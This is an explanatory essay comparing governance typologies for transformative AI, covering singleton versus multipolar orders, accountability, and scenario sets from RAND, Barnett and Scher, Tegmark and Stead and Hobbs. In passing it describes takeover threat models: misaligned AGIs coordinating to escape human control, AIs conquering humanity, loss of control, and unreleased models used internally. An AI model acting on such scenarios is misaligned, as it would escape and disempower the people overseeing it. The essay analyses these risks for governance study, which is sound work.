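# Governance typologies for transformative AI: singleton, multipolar and non-democratic regimes

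## What is being classified when people speak of governance types for advanced AI?

Governance typologies for transformative AI are schemes for sorting the political orders that might exist during or after the development of very powerful AI systems. Most sort them by how many actors hold ultimate power: a single world authority, one dominant state among weaker ones, or several rivals. Some also sort them by whether those in power are accountable to the people they govern. The typologies draw on international relations, which has long sorted worlds by their number of great powers, and on a newer literature about AI that has coined many terms of its own. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of that vocabulary, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI alone, though only a handful of these matter for sorting political orders.

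### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition is based on effects, so it applies whether one system or thousands cause the change. Some definitions are quantitative, such as one in the Institute for Law & AI review that requires a tenfold increase in the world economy's growth rate. The review points out the drawback that people may be able to apply the label only in retrospect, once the systems have spread through the economy.

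Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, but definitions differ in the level of ability they require. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the political consequences of very fast AI progress, requires performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US research organisation RAND, requires the ability to perform any intellectual task that humans can.

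Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure as well as in how high they set the bar. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that existing systems already are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of six families of definition, the claim passed under those that measure task performance but failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological profiles or efficiency in learning new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and the sixth position rules out a yes-or-no answer. Better systems will change some of these results, but they cannot settle which definition to use. This is probably tolerable when sorting political orders. Pavel and colleagues set the definitional question aside and ask what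 very capable AI, under whatever name, would do to relations between states. The definition matters more when an author attaches a date or a probability to an order that "follows AGI", since a less demanding definition brings the date forward.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its designers or users intend. The word often has a moral sense too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the view of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who speaks of matching machine objectives to human values. The narrower sense is more useful for classifying regimes because it separates technical success from political success. An AI that reliably does what a dictator intends is aligned in this sense. That is why *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "human takeover", by whoever controls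 superintelligence, as a danger alongside takeover by misaligned AI.

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that research in general would speed up as well. Total human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. At first this hardly matters, because the AI share of the total is small. Once it rivals the human share, total growth jumps towards the AI rate, and the paper concludes that a century of technological progress would then probably fit into less than ten years. The idea matters politically because elections, treaties and court cases would not speed up to match, and because the acceleration might happen inside one laboratory or country and open a gap that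 others cannot close.

A gap of that kind might amount to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The term describes an ability, which the holder might choose not to use or might lose by hesitating.

Lock-in means that a regime or a set of values has become extremely hard to change for a very long time. The term concerns how long an arrangement lasts and can apply to any kind of arrangement. A world government could be locked in, and so in principle could a standoff between two blocs.

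### How many powers, and do they answer to anyone?

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's first examples are a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship, which fit the definition equally well, although people new to the word tend to picture a tyranny. "Multipolar" describes a world of several independent actors, none able to dominate the rest. A planet divided among three police states would be multipolar, although people just as commonly take the word to imply freedom because it sounds pluralistic.

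Governance types for advanced AI differ in the number of independent powers at the top and in how each power relates to the people under it, particularly whether those people can remove their rulers or hold them to account. If they can do neither, the regime is non-democratic, whether the ruler is a person, a group, a company or an AI system.

| | Rulers answer to the governed | Rulers do not answer to the governed |
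|---|---|---|
| **One supreme authority** | A world republic with elected leaders | A world dictatorship |
| **Several independent powers** | Rival democracies | Rival autocracies |

The actual world fits none of the four cells. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) names the United States and China as the leading AI powers. Only the United States is a democracy, so the world belongs in the bottom row but straddles the two columns. Under a single authority, accountability is a property of the whole order. With several powers, it is a property of each, and the world as a whole can at best be described by the share of people, or of total power, under rulers who can lose office. Accountability also comes in degrees, so a government that holds elections but controls what voters can learn falls between the columns.

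A democracy that rules people outside its borders is harder to classify. Suppose one democratic state used AI to gain supremacy over all the others. Its leaders would still answer to its own citizens, who might consider the result democratic, but most of the people it governed would have no vote. If the test is whether the governed can remove their rulers, this order is closer to the world dictatorship than to the world republic, however well the state behaves. Authors who speak of "democratic leadership" in AI do not always say which electorate they mean.

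Some concepts in the literature span more than one category in the table. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define their subject as a scenario in which AI lets "a single actor or small group of actors" gain enough power to severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Power concentration more generally is the process by which fewer people come to hold more unchecked control over others. The definition of the extreme case has three parts: an actor acquires power, uses it to disempower the majority, and entrenches the result. A world dictatorship meets this definition. Because a small group also qualifies, a few rival autocracies might meet it too, if each had made itself irremovable. A benign world republic would not meet it, although it has a single top authority. Someone can therefore worry about extreme power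 concentration, which is the right-hand column plus lock-in, without taking a side on whether one power is better than several.

### Why a dominant state is not a singleton

A unipolar world has one actor much stronger than any other, though the others remain independent. Writers on AI sometimes use "unipolar" and "singleton" interchangeably, but research in international relations gives good reason to distinguish them. *Unrest Assured*, a 2011 article by the political scientist Monteiro about the United States after the Cold War, gives unipolarity three defining features. First, there are many legally equal states, so it is not an empire. Second, no ruler stands above them, because the strongest state's preponderance is incomplete and others keep considerable freedom of action. Third, there is only one great power.

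Monteiro describes an American military at that time ten times as powerful as any other, with a navy superior to all others combined and defence spending close to half of the world's total. Even so, eight other states, including China, Russia and North Korea, had nuclear weapons and could deter an attack from anyone, including the United States. Washington could not set Chinese taxes or redraw Russian borders, which is the sort of control that a singleton has by definition. Scholars also argued throughout the period about how soon a challenger would emerge, and in Monteiro's scheme the world stops being unipolar as soon as one does. An agency that could lose its place in this way lacks the first of Bostrom's two powers, the ability to prevent threats to its supremacy.

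If the strongest state became able to control the external behaviour of all the others, Monteiro would call it a hegemon and the system hierarchical. This is close to a singleton, although a hegemon might still let other countries run their internal affairs. A decisive strategic advantage also falls short of a singleton, because its holder could subdue everyone else but has not done so. The others stay independent only for as long as it holds back.

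Monteiro does not count the years 1945 to 1949 as unipolar, even though the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union had unquestioned superiority in conventional forces across Europe and Asia. Sole possession of a revolutionary weapon did not make its owner the sole great power. Whether sole possession of superintelligence would is an empirical question about what superintelligence can do and how fast, and we should not assume the answer by calling such a world "unipolar".

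A unipolar world goes in the bottom row of the table, with the bipolar and multipolar ones, because it has several independent powers, even though they are very unequal.

### Who builds it, who regulates it, who rules afterwards

A description such as "centralised" or "multipolar" may refer to the companies and governments that develop advanced AI, to the bodies that make and enforce rules for it, or to the distribution of political power once such AI exists. A situation can be centralised in one of these senses and multipolar in another. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of research in the field, separates at least the first two. It treats who is likely to develop and deploy advanced systems as one set of unknowns, and when and how rules could work as another.

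Countries and other parties can cooperate on regulating AI while competing to develop it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of AGI, predicts collaboration among many parties on technical standards and safety protocols, alongside secretive and distrustful competition over the AI development that states regard as strategic. A treaty on testing methods would be evidence of cooperation on regulation but would reveal little about the competition over development.

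AI development can also be centralised while political power is not. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) sets out plans for a centralised project in the United States, which by the usual measure is about as concentrated as AI development can get within one country. Yet the paper recommends a separate intelligence body to track how close China and other adversaries are to AGI. It also recommends detailed plans for what to do if China gets there, if an adversary threatens military action over the project, or if someone steals the model's weights (the file of numbers that contains what the system has learned), and it expects the government to need high-stakes diplomacy with foreign powers. These measures would make no sense if having a single project meant having a single world ruler. The plans also cover "internal power grabs". A centralised project could change how accountable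 a government is at home without changing the number of great powers.

However, the dimensions influence one another. Pavel and colleagues, who build their scenarios by crossing the centralisation of AGI development with the question of who gains power from it, warn that the two are not fully independent. If training a powerful system becomes cheap, more actors will do it, and it becomes harder for any one state to dominate. Power can also affect centralisation, since a state that restricts exports of advanced chips may reduce the number of developers. A forecaster can therefore reasonably infer "one dominant power" from "one project" if they also show that the project's lead is large, that rivals cannot copy or steal the system, and that whoever controls it can use its technical superiority to make others obey.

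### Who holds the power, and during which period

The table shows how many powers there are but not whether each is a state, a company, a coalition or an AI system, so the same cell can contain very different regimes. Bostrom allows that a superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and that even a moral code could be one if everybody followed it and enforced it on each other.

Companies are difficult to place. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. These companies have a great deal of leverage, but a government can still tax, regulate or seize a company on its territory, so a firm becomes a power in the relevant sense only when the state can no longer do this. Some companies may not be separate actors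 to begin with. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which proposes a framework for balancing power among different kinds of societal actor, mentions state-capitalist systems in which enterprises work as extensions of the state. A typology should count such a firm and its government as one power.

It is similarly hard to say whether a coalition counts as one power or several. Pavel and colleagues treat development by a small coalition as centralised, but include a broader coalition of democracies among their decentralised scenarios. A sensible test is to treat a coalition as an agreement between several powers if its members could leave and carry on alone, and as a single power otherwise.

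A further complication with AI systems is that humans might lose power without anything else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that disruption by AI could end human control even if no AI took charge. A scheme that classifies governance by who rules has no place for this outcome, and it seems wrong to call it multipolar just because there is no single ruler.

Finally, a typology may describe the transition to a world with advanced AI or the lasting order that follows. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios for how the transition could unfold, some of which involve AI progress levelling off. Pavel and colleagues study long-run geopolitical outcomes. The two studies could label the same history differently without disagreeing, because a race between several laboratories is multipolar while it lasts but may end in a singleton if one of them wins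 by enough. The reverse is also possible if governments pool their AI work in a single project for a dangerous decade and then disband it.

An arrangement meant to be temporary is much easier to defend than a permanent one, since people can correct their mistakes later. That defence only works if there is some way to end the arrangement. Stead and Hobbs point out that rulers have historically needed the cooperation of generals, officials and workers, any of whom could withdraw it, and that AI could do the work of all of them. An emergency authority that no longer needed anyone's cooperation could stay in power indefinitely.

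## Which typologies have been proposed, and how do they differ?

The published classifications differ first in what they classify. Some cover the worlds that might exist after very powerful AI arrives. Others cover what governments might do about AI before then, or the kinds of rules they might adopt. Stead and Hobbs set a threshold to identify the worst concentrations of power and do not classify anything below it.

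### Classifying outcomes

An early list is the twelve "aftermath" scenarios in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute. Four of the twelve have no superintelligence. In "1984", a human-led surveillance state bans research into superintelligence. In "Reversion", people return to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. In "Self-destruction", humanity destroys itself by other means before building superintelligence. In "Egalitarian Utopia", humans, cyborgs and uploads (minds copied into computers) live together peacefully because property has been abolished and income is guaranteed. "Libertarian Utopia" adds superintelligences to this mix and relies on property rights to keep the peace. In "Enslaved God", humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth.

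In the other six, AI is more powerful than humans. In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI runs society openly, under strict rules that most people welcome. In "Protector God", it intervenes so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. In "Gatekeeper", it does little except stop anyone from creating another superintelligence. In "Zookeeper", it keeps some humans, who feel like animals in a zoo. In "Descendants", AIs replace humans gently enough for people to regard them as worthy heirs, and in "Conquerors", they get rid of humanity.

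The twelve scenarios differ in whether superintelligence exists, who controls whom, and how the humans fare. States play little part in them, and none describes several governments that each control a superintelligence. The list is therefore more useful for asking what people would want the future to be like than how countries will behave.

The eight RAND scenarios by Pavel and colleagues are mostly about countries. They differ in how centralised AGI development is and in what happens to the power of the United States and its adversaries.

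| Geopolitical outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States gains** | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: several countries build AGI, but the US and its allies adopt it faster and restrict rivals' access to chips | *The New '90s*: the US government controls AI development directly, and others build AGI more than a year later |
| **US adversaries gain** | *Cold War 2*: the US and China build roughly equal AGI, and the US loses its clear military and economic edge | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI favours centralised rule, and China spreads its influence while the US struggles with unemployment and unrest |
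| **Both lose** | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI is cheap and spreads to companies, criminals and radicals, which overstretches states | *The AGI Coup*: misaligned AGIs work together, escape human control and become the dominant geopolitical actor |
| **AGI development stops** | *The Corked Bottle*: an AI accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, which the US and China both skirt | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears falling behind for good and takes military risks that could end in war |

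Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability. The published grid sorts futures by who gains, but the drafts shown to interviewees sorted them mainly by whether governance worked. One draft scenario had AGI flourishing under strict controls, and another had a halt. A third group covered failures of governance, in which AGI took over, one country or coalition seized control, or non-state actors brought about a "neo-medieval" order.

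Each scenario lists its assumptions, which may be more useful than the stories. The New '90s and the Coalition of Democracies both favour the United States, but they make different assumptions about attack and defence. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the government decides not to let the technology spread. In the coalition scenario, defence keeps pace with attack, and widespread use of AGI makes society more resilient. Evidence on whether defence can keep pace with attack would therefore help predict how centralised AI development will be.

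Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, distinguishes only two futures, "Singleton" and "Plural". In the Singleton future, there is a single extremely powerful AI, designed by the most trustworthy people, who also happened to build it first, and safety comes from its design. In the Plural future, which Naam prefers, there are many models, nearly everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from distributing capabilities widely.

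Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with one agency at the top, whereas Naam counts AI systems and the people who can use them. A world government could let its citizens use a hundred competing models and still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Both of Naam's futures are visions of a safe world, so a planet divided among three secretive military blocs, each with its own AI, would fit neither.

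### Classifying policies, rules and technical paths

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sort futures by how governments respond to advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and they regard loss of human control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Their four scenarios are:

- **Light-Touch.** Private companies develop AI with little government intervention, much as when Barnett and Scher were writing.
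- **US National Project.** The US government races to build superintelligence, hoping for a decisive strategic advantage that would let it shut down competing projects and perhaps impose an international regime.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Great powers keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to disrupt each other's projects.
- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere (the Off Switch), and at some point use them (the Halt), possibly for decades.

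Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four risks. "Misuse" covers catastrophic harm by malicious or careless people, and "bad lock-in" covers outcomes such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
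| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are judgements based mainly on the general descriptions of the scenarios. Someone who thinks alignment is easier than Barnett and Scher do would change the first column. The National Project would then look considerably better, but its ratings for war and lock-in would still be high. The Halt does well partly because it is rated on the assumption that it works. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of implementing it and the delay to AI's benefits separately as drawbacks.

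Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, is interested in the rules themselves and places them on five scales:

- central or decentralised authority;
- robust or minimal monitoring and enforcement;
- rules that adapt quickly or rules that endure;
- private leadership or control shared with governments and the public;
- a broad or a targeted range of social concerns.

Each end of a scale has drawbacks. For example, a central authority might coordinate better and achieve economies of scale, but decentralised institutions may be harder for an interest group to capture.

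Positions on the scales tend to be correlated, so Schiff looks at how four existing regimes combine them. In aviation, a United Nations agency adopts detailed safety standards and national authorities enforce them. Climate agreements have shared goals but weak enforcement, and under the Paris Agreement countries set their own targets. Organic food depends largely on private certifiers, some of whom work for the producers they audit. Open-source software projects are transparent and led by volunteers, but have no formal enforcement. Schiff thinks international AI governance most resembles the climate regime, because countries agree on principles and decide the details for themselves. Monitoring is more mixed, with strict safety testing in some places and private auditing in others.

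Schiff describes the American approach as decentralised because it favours separate rules for separate sectors. This meaning is unrelated to the one in the RAND grid, since a country could regulate this way whether it had one company capable of building AGI or fifty.

Other schemes start from the technology. *Advanced AI possible futures*, five scenarios by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, follows different paths of AI progress and gives each path two endings. In its "Plateau" scenario, AI runs into technical limits, and models in 2026 still make mistakes on basic reasoning tasks. AI did not stall this way in 2026, which readers can check because the scenario is dated. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published by Kritik Bakis, combines the answers to three either-or questions to get eight possible worlds. One question is whether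 progress leads to superintelligence or to "bounded and jagged" intelligence, which is impressive in some areas, weak in others and eventually hits limits.

### A threshold for extreme cases

Stead and Hobbs propose a test rather than a classification. Their framework lists ways in which each of the three parts of their definition (acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment) could happen.

Acquisition usually involves unequal access to AI. One developer might build up a lead gradually, or gain one suddenly through an intelligence explosion. Someone might also suddenly take control of existing systems by hacking them, giving them secret loyalties or seizing them by force. Access to chips and data centres can be unequal too. Even with equal access, some actors can do more with AI than others. For example, a government could combine AI with an existing security apparatus to repress its citizens.

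People may be disempowered politically, economically, militarily or through control of what they know and believe. Power could become entrenched because rulers no longer need the people they used to depend on, because a lead in AI reinforces itself until no rival can challenge it, or because society cannot function without the AI systems. AI could also preserve a ruler's values after the ruler's death, which has often been an opportunity for change.

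The test requires all three parts. A company that had an enormous lead but used it only to sell software would meet the first part but not the other two. The framework therefore distinguishes an actor that is powerful from one that has made everyone else powerless, which counting the leading actors cannot do.

One can also sort concentrations by the kind of power involved. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, uses four sources of power identified by the sociologist Michael Mann: ideological, economic, military and political. People can convert one into another, as when a business owner funds a politician, but the conversion is imperfect. For example, a powerful FBI official may find it hard to become rich or famous. The post treats political power as the natural endpoint because the other three tend to turn into it.

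### One case under every scheme

Suppose a US company is some months ahead of its closest American and Chinese rivals, and the US government reviews each of the company's models before release. The company remains private and chooses its own research. In terms of who rules, this world has several independent powers, only some of which are democracies. The company is not one of those powers, because the US government can still regulate it.

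The case belongs in the RAND grid's column for close races. The New '90s scenario requires rivals to be more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in applying it, and a government that controls development directly. This case meets neither condition, since it involves a lead of some months and a review before release. The row depends on what happens next. If the United States and its allies adopt the technology faster than China and keep advanced chips away from it, the outcome is the Coalition of Democracies. If China catches up, it is Cold War 2. Pavel and colleagues are unsure how much being first is worth, since a fast follower might get enough of the benefits. They consider relations between government and industry an additional variable, but the review does not move the case to another cell.

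In Barnett and Scher's typology, the review matters a great deal and puts the case near the border between Light-Touch and a National Project. A Light-Touch government may require strong security while leaving a company's managers in charge of its direction, and a National Project may take softer forms in which the government does not run everything. If the review produces only advice or a short delay, the case is Light-Touch. If officials can block a release, keep the model for military use and steer the company's work towards staying ahead of China, it looks more like a soft National Project. The ability to test models is also part of an Off Switch, though testing one company's products falls far short of being able to stop dangerous projects worldwide.

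A review before release also doesn't cover what the company does with a model internally. The company could use an unreleased model to speed up its AI research, which is how an intelligence explosion might start. Barnett and Scher list internal use among the ways a misaligned system could do damage. We therefore can't tell how much control a government has over development just from knowing that it reviews releases.

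On Schiff's five scales, government testing counts as robust monitoring only if a penalty or veto backs it. A single national agency that tested every model would be centralised within the United States, but without an international counterpart the world as a whole would remain decentralised. Control stays largely private. The scope is targeted if officials test mainly for dangerous capabilities, and the rules are adaptive if the agency can readily revise its tests. Within the United States, this arrangement is closest to the aviation model, without the international standards. None of the scales measures the company's lead, so the classification would be the same whether that lead was two months or five years.

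Tegmark's list does not help much with the case because nearly all the important events are still to come. "Enslaved God" would be possible if people kept control of the eventual superintelligence, and "Conquerors" if they lost it. The case is Plural for now in Naam's scheme, provided many people can use the models after the review. It would become Singleton if the company reached superintelligence first and nobody else ever caught up.

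Whether a lead of a few months could be decisive depends on how AI develops. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that even a narrow lead could be enough if progress leads to superintelligence. If AI's capabilities remain limited and uneven, rivals presumably have time to catch up.

This does not meet Stead and Hobbs's test for extreme power concentration. The company has better access to AI than others, but it has not disempowered a majority, and competitors, courts and voters can still undo its advantage. The review may prevent the company from releasing something dangerous, but it also lets officials see powerful models before the public does. Stead and Hobbs list seizing control of AI through policy, force or coercion as one way someone could acquire power almost instantly, and a government that already examines every model would be well placed to try.

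Under all the schemes, nobody rules the world in this case and the arrangement is not yet locked in. Classifying it further requires facts that the description leaves out: whether the government can refuse a release, how long the lead would last or how fast it would grow once AI did most of the research, and who can use the model during the review. It would probably be more useful to argue about these questions than about whether such a situation is "centralised".

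### Do the categories hold up?

Few of these papers claim that their categories are mutually exclusive. The categories in the RAND grid look mutually exclusive, but several scenarios fit them awkwardly. Cold War 2 describes rough parity between the United States and China, yet it appears under gains for US adversaries, because parity would be a loss compared with the present American edge. Pavel and colleagues considered a separate outcome in which both countries gain relative to everyone else, but folded it into the others, reasoning that one side usually gains more. The AGI Coup counts as a scenario with one leading actor, although it begins with a race among a few companies and the AGIs become a single force only later, when they cooperate. In The Corked Bottle, AGI development has officially stopped, but both great powers continue to fund it.

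Barnett and Scher say that reality will probably mix their scenarios, and some of them could follow one another. Threats of sabotage might arise under Light-Touch or in response to a National Project. Such threats work only if countries can monitor each other's AI projects, and that monitoring could eventually develop into something like an Off Switch. The four scenarios are probably better understood as parts or stages than as rival predictions.

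None of the schemes is exhaustive, and Pavel and colleagues say so about theirs. Their grid has no cell for a project that the United States and China run together, or for a future in which a third country gains most. Barnett and Scher have no scenario for a successful Chinese national project, and mention China pulling ahead only as one way the American project could fail. Adding more variables does not solve the problem. The Centre for Future Generations started from 25 parameters, which would give more than 33 million combinations even if each had only two settings, and developed five scenarios.

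The gaps may not matter much for planning, since a few well-chosen scenarios can still show which assumptions matter most. They matter more when someone argues by elimination. Barnett and Scher reject three of their scenarios as reckless and favour the fourth, the Halt, but none of the four is an international project that proceeds cautiously without a prior halt. They mention a joint project, similar to the European physics laboratory CERN, as something that might come during a long moratorium. A reader could accept all their objections to the other three scenarios and still ask why the project could not come first. They would presumably answer that alignment may take decades of research, so the case for the Halt depends more on that claim than on the comparison between scenarios.

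The schemes also differ in how prescriptive they are. Barnett and Scher, like Naam, state their preferences openly, so readers can allow for them. Schiff mostly describes and forecasts. The viewpoint is less obvious in the RAND study. Pavel and colleagues do not attach specific policy recommendations to their scenarios, but they define outcomes by what the United States gains or loses, and they conclude that investing in American leadership is a sound strategy across several of the favourable futures. An Indian or Brazilian planner could reuse their assumptions about cost, speed and the balance between attack and defence, but would have to redefine the outcomes.

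For the study of non-democratic rule, a bigger weakness is that several schemes use a proxy for regime type, which in the RAND grid is the country. In The New '90s, the US government directly controls the most advanced AI, and Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI will not undermine the state's legitimacy. They do not ask whether citizens could still restrain a government with that much power. If a president used AI to escape elections, the scenario would stay in the same cell as long as the United States stayed ahead. Regime type does drive the result in Authoritarian Advantage, but the autocracy is China. Tegmark's "Enslaved God" has a similar gap, since the humans in control could be a democracy or a dictator.

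Naam associates a plural world with democracy and a single AI with the danger of tyranny. *Extreme power concentration* gives a reason to doubt this link. If AI replaces the soldiers, officials and workers on whom rulers and employers depend, these people lose their leverage, and the post points out that this shifts power "even in a multipolar world". Competition among AI companies would affect which owners of capital received the gains, but not the shift away from labour. The argument depends on AI and robots being able to do most human work and on governments not stepping in to spread the gains. Neither is certain. If the argument is even partly right, a world with many AIs could still consist of many states that no longer answer to their people.

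Barnett and Scher avoid this problem by rating the risk of bad lock-in separately for every scenario. Even Halt, the scenario they prefer, gets a middling score, because whoever controls the world's computing power could abuse it. One could add a similar rating to the RAND grid by asking, for each cell where a state gains power, whether its people could still remove their government. The New '90s would then split into two scenarios with the same balance of power between countries but very different lives for Americans, depending on whether they could still remove their government.

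## What is a singleton, and what are the arguments for and against one?

The idea of uniting humanity under one authority is much older than concern about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) discusses medieval versions such as Dante's, in which a universal monarch judges disputes between kings. Bostrom's singleton is a more abstract version that could exist without a ruler or government.

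### What counts as a singleton

An authority is a singleton if it can prevent threats to its supremacy and control its domain, whether or not it uses those powers. An authority that could redraw every border but left them alone would still qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach, because they could challenge it.

A self-enforcing moral code is probably the least familiar form of singleton. Such a code might require followers to treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough people followed it, outsiders would be worse off staying out and would join from self-interest. If followers could also detect and punish breaches, the code might spread to everyone. It would count as a singleton only if it were detailed enough to make world society act towards common goals, which a universal rule against murder presumably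 would not be.

Bostrom also allows for a singleton formed by convergence, in which all sufficiently advanced cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values. The values and the people who hold them would together be an "agency" in a broad sense. This example seems weaker than the others, because it is hard to see what would stop a later group from changing its mind and challenging the consensus if nobody enforces it.

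Like a liberal democracy, a singleton could contain many people and groups with different goals, and they or their elected representatives could decide what it does. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton that hardly anyone noticed, because it did little beyond guaranteeing security, much like the "Protector God" in Tegmark's list. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and meddlesome like a large human bureaucracy.

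World government in the ordinary sense is therefore only one type of singleton, and weak forms of it are not singletons. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal Ethics & International Affairs, separates writers who want a softer form of global "governance" from those who want a full world state. Of the two, only the full world state would have the powers in Bostrom's definition.

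### What a singleton could solve

Any singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. For example, a singleton could make two states in an arms race spend less on weapons, which both might prefer but neither can safely do alone.

Bostrom gives three other examples. One is a race to colonise space, which would use up much of the universe's resources unless a singleton prevented it, according to a model by the economist Robin Hanson. Another is evolutionary competition that favours traits nobody wants, which a singleton could counter by changing what succeeds. The last is extreme inequality, where one state, group or person gains a decisive technological advantage and takes most of the world's resources.

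The inequality example is an unusual argument for a singleton, since the winner might well become one. Bostrom argues that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. His argument therefore favours a singleton that people set up by agreement, before anyone knows who will be ahead, and counts against one that a victor imposes. The ability to solve a coordination problem does not guarantee a good solution, since a world dictator could end every arms race and keep the resources this freed up.

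It is also unclear how many of these problems require a singleton. Under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, with no world authority to force them. But Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that decades of effort at nuclear disarmament produced only limited reductions, even though the Cold War powers all accepted that the danger was real and could have saved over ten trillion dollars by disarming. Treaties seem to work less well when a country could gain a military advantage by cheating.

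### One failure becomes everyone's failure

The main argument against a singleton is that it might be a bad one. States can go bad too, but other states limit the damage. If a government ruins its economy, competitors may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and technology developed elsewhere may still reach it. Reformers can also cite more successful countries as examples, and in extreme cases other states may invade. Bostrom notes that a bad singleton would have none of these protections, because there would be nothing outside it.

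Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies within itself. People could then compare the results of different policies and move between regions, which would help with honest mistakes. This would protect people much less from bad rulers, who could abolish the variety whenever it became inconvenient.

Creating a singleton could be dangerous, especially if one country tried to do it by force while others still had the means to resist. Rousseau raised this objection in 1756 to a proposed federation of European states. He thought the princes would never agree to it, so creating it would take a revolution, which might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. Bostrom adds that trying to stop a singleton from forming could also do harm in some situations.

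In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant preferred a voluntary federation of independent republics to a single world state. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world state would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy.

By despotism Kant meant that the same person or body makes the laws and carries them out, and can therefore change the rules to suit each case. Whether a government is despotic in this sense depends on whether it separates these powers, not on whether it is a monarchy or an elected assembly. In *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), Fang finds two reasons why Kant thought individual states could gradually reform but was less hopeful about a world state. First, rulers who fear war need a strong economy, so they have to leave people enough freedom for trade and industry, which also helps people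 become politically informed. A world ruler would have no rivals and so no such incentive. Second, the affairs of a world state would be so remote from daily life that people would lose interest in discussing them, and Kant relied on public discussion to restrain those in power.

Other scholars read Kant differently. Pauline Kleingeld argues that Kant opposed only the violent creation of a world state, and Arthur Ripstein reads the passage about despotism as a rejection of colonialism. Fang replies that Kant believed most states had begun in violence, so he could not have meant that a violent origin made a state despotic. In any case, Kant did not oppose political unity as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world republic as his ultimate ideal and the federation as a realistic step short of it.

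Modern communications weaken the argument from distance, and large democracies already govern people who live thousands of miles from the capital. But a singleton would still have no rivals. For Bostrom, outside competition helps to repair a state that has gone wrong, and for Kant it also gives rulers a reason to behave better in the first place.

Defenders of world government answer that the present system has its own kind of despotism. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, points out that a sovereign state can kill foreigners in a war without being accountable to them or to any higher authority. Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, rejects the assumption that a global state would bring tyranny. Wendt's comparison is fair, but does not show the two dangers are equally bad. People under a bad world state would have nowhere to flee and no foreign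 power to help them, and the regime might last much longer.

### The vulnerable world argument

In 2019 Bostrom gave a more urgent reason for strong global governance. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We cannot put a ball back once we have drawn it, and we cannot rule out that the urn contains a black one.

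Nuclear weapons show how this might happen. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret forever or remove the materials from circulation, and some people would use it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion, would destroy a city even at great cost to themselves.

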